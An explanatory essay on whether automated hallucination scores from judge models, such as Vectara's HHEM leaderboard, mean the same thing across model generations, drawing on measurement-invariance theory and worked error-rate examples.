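# Whether automated hallucination scores mean the same thing across model generations

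## How one model scores another's hallucinations, and what a trend is taken to show

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can write fluently whether or not it has grounds for what it writes. Researchers call part of its output a hallucination if it is false or if the material supplied to the model does not support it. For example, a summary may include an invented name, or a legal brief may cite a case that does not exist. People can catch such errors by checking the text against its source, but this is slow and new models appear every few weeks. Several organisations therefore use a second model to do the checking and publish the results as a leaderboard, which ranks the models and lists a percentage for each.

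A candidate model writes responses, and a judge model scores them. The candidate's hallucination rate is the share of its scored responses that the judge flags. Readers compare these rates across model generations, which are groups of candidate models from the same period or of the same design, such as pre-2022 summarizers, early chat models, or later reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. If the newer generation has a lower rate, most readers conclude that it hallucinates less. They may be right, but the conclusion depends on assumptions about the judge that nobody can check from the rates alone.

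### Supported by the source, or true

The word "hallucination" covers two faults. A response lacks factual consistency, which many researchers call faithfulness, when it includes something that the source supplied with the request doesn't support. It lacks factuality when it includes something false about the world, whatever the source contains.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google Research, 2020) gives an example of the difference between being supported by a source and being true. Several models summarized BBC news articles in one sentence each. One article reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. An early GPT model's summary said 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article. The BBC journalist's own one-sentence summary gives the same year.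 The GPT summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist, which is both unsupported and false. A summary can also be consistent with an article but untrue if it repeats the article's mistake.

Whether to count "2016" against a model is a choice. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers, but argued that a summarizer may add background knowledge if it is correct. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, is stricter on its widely cited hallucination leaderboard. It instructs the models in its prompt to use only the passage provided, so "2016" would count as a hallucination there.

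Rates for the two faults can differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the 15 best models on Vectara's board. It gives rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 open knowledge questions, but warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

### From an article to a percentage

Vectara scores hallucinations with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), named after Simon Hughes, who led its development. Vectara describes the scoring in three steps.

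1. The candidate model receives an article from a collection that Vectara keeps private, along with a prompt asking for a concise, factual summary.
2. HHEM compares the summary with the article and returns a number from 0 (no support in the article) to 1 (full support).
3. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the board reports the percentage of articles whose summaries fell below that line.

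The current collection holds 7,731 articles. If a model summarizes 7,600 of them and 380 of the summaries score below 0.5, its hallucination rate is 380 divided by 7,600, or 5%. The calculation excludes the 131 articles the model declined to summarize. Vectara also publishes the answer rate, here 98.3%, so that a model cannot improve its standing unnoticed by refusing difficult articles.

The 0.5 threshold discards much of the information in the scores. A summary that scores 0.49 counts as hallucinated, just like one that scores 0.02, while one that scores 0.51 does not. A summary with one wrong date counts the same as one with an invented paragraph. Vectara introduces the board as a tool for comparing the "factuality" of models, but HHEM compares each summary only with its source article, so the board measures consistency with that article. The score is still used outside Vectara, and the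 OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it with the same 0.5 cut-off.

### Three kinds of judge

HHEM is a fairly small **trained classifier** that only compares a text with its source. Classifiers like this grew out of research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. In the setup that *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes, the source is the premise, a claim from the response is the hypothesis, and the model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models it scores.

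A **prompted language model** is a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. An evaluator gives it the source, the response and written instructions, and asks for a verdict. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes two other leaderboards that work this way. Galileo's Hallucination Index relies on GPT-4o alone. FACTS Grounding combines the verdicts of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so that no single judge can favour its own output unchecked. Vectara's *HHEM v2* dismisses prompted judges as slow, expensive and often inaccurate, though Vectara sells the alternative. Cherif adds that a prompted judge's own tendency to hallucinate affects its verdicts.

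A **claim-by-claim checker** splits the response into individual claims and tests each one against the source. From the Goldwin summary, it would extract one claim each about the candidate's name, his party and the year. A classifier or a prompted model can judge each claim. Whoever runs the test must decide whether one unsupported claim counts the whole response as hallucinated or only lowers the share of supported claims, and the two rules produce different rates from the same text.

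### How often the judge is wrong

To find out how far a judge can be trusted, researchers have people label a set of responses and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Tamber and colleagues did this for FaithJudge, a judge they built by prompting OpenAI's o3-mini model with other summaries of the same article in which people had already marked the hallucinations. The test material was FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries that ten different models wrote of 75 articles. Leaving aside 151 summaries that the annotators put in the doubtful or harmless categories, the counts were these:

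| Label given by people | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly hallucinated responses that the judge flags, which is 322 out of 396, or 81.3%. *Specificity* is the share of truly consistent responses that it passes, which is 176 out of 203, or 86.7%. Both figures treat the human labels as the truth, but annotators also disagree among themselves, and Tamber and colleagues found some labels that were plainly mistaken.

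*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 84.0% in this case. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute when hallucinations are rare. Take an invented judge that passes everything:

| Label given by people | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Consistent | 0 | 950 | 950 |

This judge is right 95% of the time but detects no hallucinations. Its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

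*Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement between judge and people with the agreement that chance alone would produce. People called 396 of the 599 FaithBench summaries hallucinated, and FaithJudge flagged 349. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, those totals would lead one to expect roughly the following counts:

| Label given by people | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
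|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 230.7 | 165.3 | 396 |
| Consistent | 118.3 | 84.7 | 203 |

Chance would thus yield 315.4 agreements, or 52.7%. The real number was 498, or 83.1%. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (0.831 − 0.527) / (1 − 0.527) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample. If only 5% of the summaries had contained hallucinations, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had a kappa of about 0.32. A lower kappa on newer models' text therefore does not by itself prove that the judge has become worse.

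FaithJudge's figures are relatively high because it had human annotations of the same articles. The usual judges do worse without them. Tamber and colleagues tested a range of these judges on four collections of human-labelled summaries. The open version of HHEM averaged a balanced accuracy of 65.8% on whole summaries and 67.1% claim by claim. GPT-4o reached 77.4% on whole summaries with the best prompt, and 73.0% claim by claim. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which developed HHEM, so they had no obvious reason to favor GPT-4o. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* had earlier reported that HHEM outperformed GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both older than GPT-4o.

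Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* suggests that a judge's sensitivity varies with the material it scores. It compares the open HHEM with the commercial version that scores the leaderboard. On one set of news summaries, the commercial version caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated ones at every article length, while the open version caught at most 37.7%. The open version's sensitivity also changed with the material. When the source was longer than 4,608 characters, it fell from 52.6% to 32.8% on one set of transcripts but rose from 34.5% to 66.8% on another.

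### From a falling rate to less hallucination

In February 2025, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen plotted the HHEM scores of 72 models against their release dates in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (Nielsen, 2025). The fitted line drops by 3 percentage points a year and reaches zero in February 2027. Nielsen cautioned that a regression line is not a true predictor and did not expect the rate to reach exactly zero, but he did expect hallucination to become insignificant in most domains by then. He advised companies planning AI products to wait for that.

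Others have read the numbers the same way. TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT* took HHEM rates below 2% as a sign that rates would fall well below 1%. In a Taiwanese commentary, *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"), 張 (2026) put the overall rate for language models at 38% in 2021 and 8.2% now. 張 doubts that the gain is evenly spread, but names no test behind the two figures. They cannot both come from Vectara's leaderboard, which opened in 2023.

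Three months after Nielsen's article, IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) applied the same reasoning to rising scores, reporting in its headline that hallucinations were getting worse. OpenAI and Google had brought their rates on Vectara's test down to 1 or 2%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 14.3% and OpenAI's o3 scored 6.8%. Optimists and pessimists used the same leaderboard, and both took a change in the score for a change in the models.

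Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The score counts the same thing for both generations.
2. The judge makes the same errors on both generations' text.
3. The judge and the test did not change in between.

*Conclusion:* the difference in scores is a difference in hallucination.

A 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues gave reason to doubt the first premise. Most of the unsupported additions they examined were wrong, but models pretrained on large bodies of general text had the highest share of correct ones. If later models add more correct details like "2016" and fewer false ones like "Zac Goldwin", a strict consistency score will still count both as the same kind of error. A reader who cares about falsehood would then need a different measure.

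For the second premise, some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. If *h* is the true share of hallucinated responses, the judge will on average flag

sensitivity × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*)

of all responses. The second term consists of false alarms, and when *h* is small it can be the larger of the two. Let 5% of the summaries in both generations be hallucinated, and let the judge catch 80% of those in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the older models' consistent summaries and 2% of the newer models', the published rate falls from 8.75% to 5.9%. That is a drop of about a third, and the models hallucinate exactly as often as before. Specialists in testing call the property that rules this out measurement invariance: equally good responses must have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from.

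It is easy to miss when the third premise fails. Stanford HAI compared the hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% in its 2026 edition with the previous year's 1.3% to 2.9%, and explained that the results reflect a different set of models. But Vectara had also changed the articles and the prompt.

This can happen even when the judge is good at comparing models released in the same month. If it misses half the hallucinations of every current model and raises false alarms about all of them equally often, it will still rank those models correctly. But if it missed only a quarter of their predecessors' hallucinations, its scores will exaggerate the improvement between generations or show one that didn't happen.

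## What it takes for a score to mean the same thing in two groups

Psychologists worried about measurement invariance long before anyone scored chatbots. A badly translated question, for instance, can make an anxiety score mean different things in Japan and in Canada. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the property a formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every true value y and every group g

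X is the score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait it should reflect. The score means the same thing in two groups if cases with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, F, regardless of their group, g. The groups may still have different average scores, as long as the whole difference comes from ξ.

Vandenberg and Lance (2000), in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature*, called invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups, but found that organisational researchers rarely tested it. Wu, Li and Zumbo also count the same respondents at different times as groups, which is closer to a leaderboard that scores one company's models year after year. On such a leaderboard, the cases are responses, the groups are model generations, and the trait is factual consistency.

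### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test invariance on questionnaires with several items. Suppose a judge gives each summary separate marks for its names, its figures and its account of events, and all three marks should reflect one trait, factual consistency. A common model treats the mark on item *i* as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The loading λ_i is the number of marks gained per unit of consistency. The intercept α_i is the expected mark when ξ is zero, and the residual ε_i is noise unrelated to consistency. Researchers fit this equation to both groups, require more of its parts to be equal across the groups at each step, and check whether the fit gets worse.

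| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the trait | The structure of the trait, but no amounts |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences and correlations within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' averages |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Spreads, and shares above or below a cut-off |

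Suppose a judge has a loading of 0.5 for both generations, but an intercept of 2.0 for older models and 2.3 for newer ones. Metric invariance holds because the loadings are equal, so a researcher can ask whether a new prompt improves the older models' summaries more than the newer models'. But the researcher can't use average scores to compare the two generations' consistency. Two summaries with the same consistency of 4 would score 4.0 and 4.3, and the newer model would look better by 0.3 only because its intercept is higher.

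Comparing hallucination rates requires strict invariance, because a rate is the share of summaries that score below a cut-off. Suppose equally well-supported summaries average 0.7 on a classifier's scale in both generations, with normally distributed errors. With a threshold of 0.5, 2.3% of older models' summaries fall below it if their standard deviation is 0.1, while 9.1% of newer models' summaries do if theirs is 0.15, a rate four times as high. A pass mark is also a cut-off, and Meredith argued that fairness in tests for jobs and university places requires strict invariance.

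Loadings can differ a great deal between groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard personality questionnaire 100 times on GPT-4 for *Position*, a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. A score on this item therefore cannot represent the same trait in GPT-4 as in a person.

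Sühr and colleagues also warn against assuming invariance between two language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who trains a model on legal material can raise its overall score without making it generally more intelligent. They accept that MMLU scores still rank models by how well they do on that exam. However, their measurements compared GPT-4 with people, so their warning about comparing models is an argument they did not test.

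### Items that favour one group

Educational testers often look for unfairness in individual questions. A maths problem about cricket scores may be easier for pupils who know the game than for equally able pupils who don't. This is called differential item functioning. It is *uniform* if one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, and *non-uniform* if the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* (Meredith and Teresi, 2006) discusses how this relates to the factor equation. Roughly, unequal intercepts produce the uniform kind and unequal loadings produce the non-uniform kind.

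A gap in the raw results on an item may arise because one group is better at maths, not because the item is unfair, so testers compare pupils of equal ability. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised one common method in 1959 for studies of disease. The tester sorts pupils into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of a right answer within each band, and pools the odds ratios. A pooled ratio of 1 means that neither group has an advantage on the item, on average.

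The total score can stand in for ability only if most of the test is fair. On a leaderboard, one judge marks every response, so a bias against one generation would distort both the item scores and the total. Matching across generations therefore has to rely on something other than the judge's own scores, and human labels are the obvious choice.

### Invariance for a judge that says yes or no

A leaderboard judge ends with one of two verdicts, and human annotators usually sort responses into two classes as well. Let ξ be 1 for a hallucinated response and 0 for a consistent one. The factor equation then becomes

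chance of a flag = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × ξ

The probability that the judge flags a consistent response is its false-alarm rate, and the probability that it flags a hallucinated one is its sensitivity. The intercept is therefore the false-alarm rate, and the loading is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags both classes equally often. The variance of a yes/no verdict is determined by its probability, so invariance needs no separate condition on the residuals. A judge is invariant across two generations exactly when its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

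Averaging over all responses replaces ξ with the true hallucination rate *h*, which gives the earlier formula for the published rate as the sum of hallucinations caught and false alarms.

Two invented cases show how far the published rate can stray from the true one. Each row describes 1,000 responses.

| Case and generation | Truly hallucinated | Of these, flagged | Truly consistent | Of these, flagged | Published rate |
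|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False improvement, older | 100 | 80 | 900 | 45 | 12.5% |
| False improvement, newer | 100 | 60 | 900 | 45 | 10.5% |
| False decline, older | 100 | 80 | 900 | 45 | 12.5% |
| False decline, newer | 80 | 64 | 920 | 92 | 15.6% |

In the false improvement, both generations hallucinate in 10% of responses and the judge's specificity stays at 0.95. Its sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, perhaps because the newer models' errors are harder to spot, so the published rate drops by 2 points. In the false decline, the true rate falls from 10% to 8% and sensitivity stays at 0.8, but specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.90. The extra false alarms raise the published rate to 15.6%, even though the newer models hallucinate less.

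Errors on consistent responses affect the published rate more because consistent responses are more common. At a true rate of 10%, a one-point change in specificity moves the published rate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for sensitivity. A rise in specificity from 95% to 97.2% would produce the same 2-point drop as the fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%. At a true rate of 2%, a one-point change in specificity has 49 times the effect of a one-point change in sensitivity.

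Epidemiologists have long known this problem as differential misclassification, and Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, applied their algebra to language models. In each group, the published rate exceeds the true one by

*b* = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*) − (1 − sensitivity) × *h*

The published difference between two groups equals the true difference plus the difference between their values of *b*. In the false improvement, *b* falls from 2.5 points to 0.5, which accounts for the entire 2-point drop in the published score.

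Even when sensitivity and specificity are equal in both groups, *b* can differ because it also depends on *h*. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups, a true fall from 10% to 8% appears as a fall from 12.5% to 11%. The published change is the true change multiplied by J, here 0.75. Invariance therefore preserves the direction of a trend if J is positive, but not its size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same compression in accuracy scores, where an imperfect judge tends to overstate low accuracy and understate high accuracy. The judge in this example overstates the hallucination rate when it is below 20% and understates it when it is above 20%.

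Invariance doesn't make a judge good, either. A judge that passed everything would be perfectly invariant but useless. Real judges show a milder form of this problem. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gave seven judges texts with small edits, some changing only the register and others the substance. Where the judges were steady under changes of register, they scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance.

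Whether a judge is invariant also depends on what counts as equal standing. If the newer models' hallucinations are subtler, a judge may treat equally subtle errors from old and new models alike and still miss more of the newer models' errors. A psychologist could reasonably call that judge invariant with respect to a finer trait that includes subtlety. But the leaderboard reports only the share of hallucinated responses, and that share is wrong in the same way whether the judge misses errors because they are subtle or for some other reason.

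### How a test would run

The test needs responses whose true standing is known for each generation. It could go as follows.

1. Models from both generations respond to the same prompts, with the same articles and instructions.
2. People label every response as hallucinated or consistent, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge decided.
3. The judge, in one fixed version, scores all the responses.
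4. A logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes/no outcome, relates the judge's verdict to the human label and the generation.

With *H* = 1 for a response that people labelled hallucinated and *G* = 1 for the newer generation, the regression is

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁*H* + β₂*G* + β₃*H* × *G*

The coefficient β₂ is the change in false alarms between generations, and β₂ + β₃ is the change in sensitivity, both in log-odds. Invariance requires β₂ and β₃ to be zero. A real drop in hallucination affects neither coefficient, since the regression compares only responses with the same human label.

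| Newer generation, compared with a judge at sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95 | β₂ | β₃ |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the judge's errors | 0 | 0 |
| False improvement: sensitivity 0.6 | 0 | −0.98 |
| False decline: specificity 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Harsher throughout: sensitivity 0.894, specificity 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

The judge that is harsher throughout shows uniform differential functioning. The two worked cases show the non-uniform kind, which is why the regression needs the interaction term β₃. In the false improvement case, the Mantel–Haenszel method would pool an odds ratio of 2.67 among hallucinated responses with a ratio of 1 among consistent ones, giving 1.37. If sensitivity and specificity both fell, the two ratios would lie on opposite sides of 1 and could cancel out.

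The labelling takes a lot of work. A study needs about 80 hallucinated responses per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.6 at the 5% significance level. If 10% of responses are hallucinated, annotators must read about 800 from each generation. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 takes about 430 consistent responses per generation. Researchers can reduce the work by labelling mostly difficult or flagged responses, but then they must weight the results to represent the full set. Crayton found that for one type of prompt, 67% of a scorer's flags were right in a sample of hard cases and 96% in a balanced sample.

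Crayton's experiment is close to this design, but compares prompts instead of model generations. Six models answered questions about 180 nonexistent cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of unsupported claims it caught. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

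Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. A follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one when measured by the scorer, but by only 2.3 points, an increase that could have been zero, when measured by the reference labels. The scorer's estimate was 7 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both measures. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the experiment shows that the difference between two automatic raters can vary with the prompt, but it doesn't show which rater was right.

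It also shows that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, yet the test of whether they were equal gave a p-value of 0.105, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The highest rate was based on only 21 responses without unsupported claims. A leaderboard that reported "no significant difference" from a sample that small would give readers little reassurance. Intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity would be more informative, because readers could put the endpoints into the formula for the published rate.

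### Why the judge's scores are not enough

Each published rate depends on three unknowns: the true rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. Two generations therefore give two published rates and six unknowns. In the first worked case, the published rate fell from 12.5% to 10.5% because the judge lost sensitivity while the true rate stayed at 10%. But a judge that kept its original error rates would have produced the same two numbers if the true rate had fallen from 10% to 7.3%. Scoring more articles would make both percentages more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

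Reliability statistics do not solve this. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu built the answers from known parts, and so knew the right verdict for every point. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items rank those who take it, was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231). In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were. A change in such a coefficient between generations could therefore easily come from the models' text rather than from the judge's accuracy.

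Some researchers try to estimate a judge's errors without labels by collecting several verdicts on the same item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models the repeated verdicts as coming from two hidden classes, and estimates the size of the classes and the error rates from the pattern of verdicts. The method requires, among other assumptions, that J is positive. Unlike majority voting, it can work when a judge is wrong more often than right on one class. For hallucination, it has difficulty with errors that the judge makes every time. If the judge always accepts a plausible invented date, ten out of ten verdicts will mark the date as correct, which is the same pattern a real date could produce.

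Item response theory, which many testing organisations use to put exams on a common scale, meets the same obstacle. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. Their model gives each text *j* a hidden quality θ_j, and gives each wording *p* of the judge's prompt its own discrimination α_p and its own thresholds β_pk. The chance of a rating of at least *k* is

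P(Y_pj ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

High discrimination means the rating rises steeply as quality passes the threshold. Choi and colleagues made three minor variants of each prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms, and treated the original and its variants like four exam questions about the same texts. A judge had to give similar measurements under all four versions, and differences in quality had to account for at least 70% of the variation in its estimates.

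As judges of the factual consistency of news summaries, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout met both conditions. GPT-4o mini failed badly on stability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was stable but reached only 55% on the other measure. Zhu argues that this percentage doesn't measure the judge alone, because it also depends on how much the summaries differ in quality. The objection seems right, and it would matter more in comparisons between generations. If newer models' summaries are all similarly good, the percentage can fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

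Choi and colleagues did not compare candidate models, and they left a judge's preferences for its own text and for long text to future work on differential item functioning. That work will need outside information, because their equation can't separate a harsher judge from worse summaries. Suppose the judge is harsher on newer models under every version of the prompt. Raising all the thresholds for those models by some amount has exactly the same effect on the ratings as lowering the quality of all their texts by that amount. Their current statistical model would count the judge's harshness as poor summary quality.

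### Objections to the test

A psychologist comparing two countries can sample thousands of people from each, but a "group" of language models may have only one member. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed whether a model is an individual or a population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) treats each of 17 models as an individual and leaves out factor analysis because it is unclear how to assemble a representative sample of models.

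The yes/no test partly avoids this problem because its units are responses, and one model can produce as many as a study needs. But the result applies only to that model and that kind of prompt. A claim about a generation needs several models from each generation. A study with three older and three newer models and 500 responses from each has 3,000 verdicts but only six models. Some of those may be variants of the same base model, as many on public leaderboards are. With so few independent models, one unusual model could be mistaken for a difference between generations.

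Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, either. Ten summaries of a confusing article may all mislead the judge in the same way. If verdict errors on the same article had a correlation of 0.2, FaithBench's 750 summaries of 75 articles would carry about as much information on the judge's overall accuracy as 268 independent ones. Using the same articles for both generations helps, since an article's difficulty affects both. The analysis must keep each article's summaries together, as Crayton did by resampling whole questions rather than single responses.

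The human labels cause a harder problem. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 for both generations, and annotators make no mistakes on the older models' text. In 1,000 newer responses, they overlook 30 of the 100 hallucinations because the writing is smoother. Those 30 are labeled consistent along with the 900 responses that really are, and the judge correctly flags 24 of them. Added to its 45 real false alarms, these make 69 apparent false alarms in 930 responses, so its specificity appears to drop from 95% to 92.6%. The regression would then attribute the annotators' errors to bias in the judge.

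The distortion would remain even if annotators were equally careless with both generations. If they missed 30% of hallucinations in each, and the true rates were 20% and 10%, the same judge would appear to have a specificity of 89.8% for the older models and 92.6% for the newer. It would help to have several annotators per response, and to blindly recheck every response on which they and the judge disagree, plus a sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements could raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it.

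The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues make a more general complaint, that invariance tests are too strict. They argue that in cross-cultural surveys, the traits on which countries differ most tend to fail these tests. When one country's answers crowd near the end of a scale, they vary little, so correlations and loadings shrink. Other survey researchers reply that the outside evidence Welzel prefers is comparable across countries only if the measurements are. Welzel's complaint applies less to the test described here, which compares error rates directly instead of relying on correlations. Still, no judge will have exactly equal error rates for any two models, so a leaderboard should report how large a difference it can tolerate. A gap of half a percentage point in specificity would barely affect a fall from 20% to 5%, but it could account for most of a fall from 1.8%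 to 1.2%.

### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to test a hallucination judge for invariance across generations of candidate models. Large studies of judges usually vary the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), for example, collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models and found that a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. This is a reason to distrust a judge's general reputation, but it gives no error rates for older and newer candidates.

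The nearest test concerns right and wrong answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two candidate models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, with Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.382 for Qwen but only 0.094 for Gemma 3, which means the judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, J was 0.528 for Qwen and 0.181 for Gemma 3. In mathematics the gaps were much smaller, and both judges' intervals for the difference included zero.

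Because of these gaps, Mistral Large's raw scores in mathematics favoured the wrong model by 4.6 points, although the other model was truly 0.3 points more accurate. In one comparison, Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them, and the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler's two candidates differ in maker and size as well as age, and judging exam answers is a different task from checking a summary against an article. Even so, the results show that a judge's error rates can depend on the model it is scoring.

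Other evidence is more reassuring. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors to find invented content that Qwen3-32B had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested them on reviews in which Mistral Small 3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B had made the insertions. Results on the main measures changed by 0.01 to 0.05. However, all three models followed the same procedure and list of error types, so their insertions were probably more alike than the mistakes that different generations make unprompted.

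*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a detector on responses from six models. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated response as more suspect than a random consistent one, was fairly steady across the six, ranging from 0.858 to 0.934. But AUROC doesn't depend on where a leaderboard sets its threshold. If the detector rated every response from one model as more suspect by the same small amount, its AUROC for that model would not change, but the model's published hallucination rate would rise.

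*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a routine check of this kind. It converts judge scores into predictions of a trusted label, such as a human rating, and tests separately for each candidate system whether those predictions are right on average. If a candidate fails, the evaluator must either collect more labels and recalibrate or not publish a level for it. A leaderboard that adopted this rule would need new labels for every new model.

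## What a hallucination rate counts, and when the count changes

Human labels for every new model's output would show whether a judge treats old and new text alike, but only if the annotators agree on what a hallucination is, and often they don't. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used three labels for suspect content because experts disputed some cases.

- *Unwanted* content contradicts the passage, or adds something to it that is not true.
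- *Benign* content clearly goes beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- *Questionable* content may or may not be a hallucination, depending on whom one asks.

In the summaries of the London mayoral article, "Zac Goldwin" would be an unwanted hallucination and "2016" a benign one. Other cases are harder to label. Bao and colleagues imagine a summary that says water is odourless when the source passage says it has a smell. The summary contradicts its source but is factually correct, so its label depends on whether a reader would welcome the correction.

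### How the labels move a ranking

Bao and colleagues took summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard and kept the passages whose summaries five automatic detectors most often disagreed about. Eleven annotators, about half graduate students and half machine learning engineers, labeled every suspect span. At least two annotators read each summary. They worked alone at first and then discussed their disagreements, but anyone who was still confident could keep their original label. Each annotator's verdict on a summary was the worst label they gave any of its spans, so a summary with one benign addition and one invented name counted as unwanted.

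Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but allows for more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes alone, 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third class. Even these figures probably overstate the annotators' agreement, which was sometimes as low as zero in the solo round, before the discussions raised it.

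A leaderboard has to put the borderline cases on one side of the line or the other, and its choice can reorder the models. These are the rates for five of the ten, with their ranks in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
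| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5) | 59.0% (4) | 65.6% (2) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |

The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases, on which most detectors did little better than guessing. All the percentages are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that each was calculated from 61 summaries. On that basis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 summaries with unwanted content and Gemini 1.5 Flash had 32. When all three labels are counted, the totals are 51 for Claude and 40 for Gemini. Both comparisons use the same summaries, but 13 of Claude's had nothing worse than a benign addition, compared with 4 of Gemini's. The gap of two summaries could easily be luck, so the difference between fourth and fifth place means little, but the gap of 11 in the other direction is harder to attribute to luck.

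GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed in the top two under every definition of hallucination, and Cohere's Command-R always came last. Bao and colleagues found that their rankings broadly matched Vectara's. The definition matters most for models that add a lot of true material, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.
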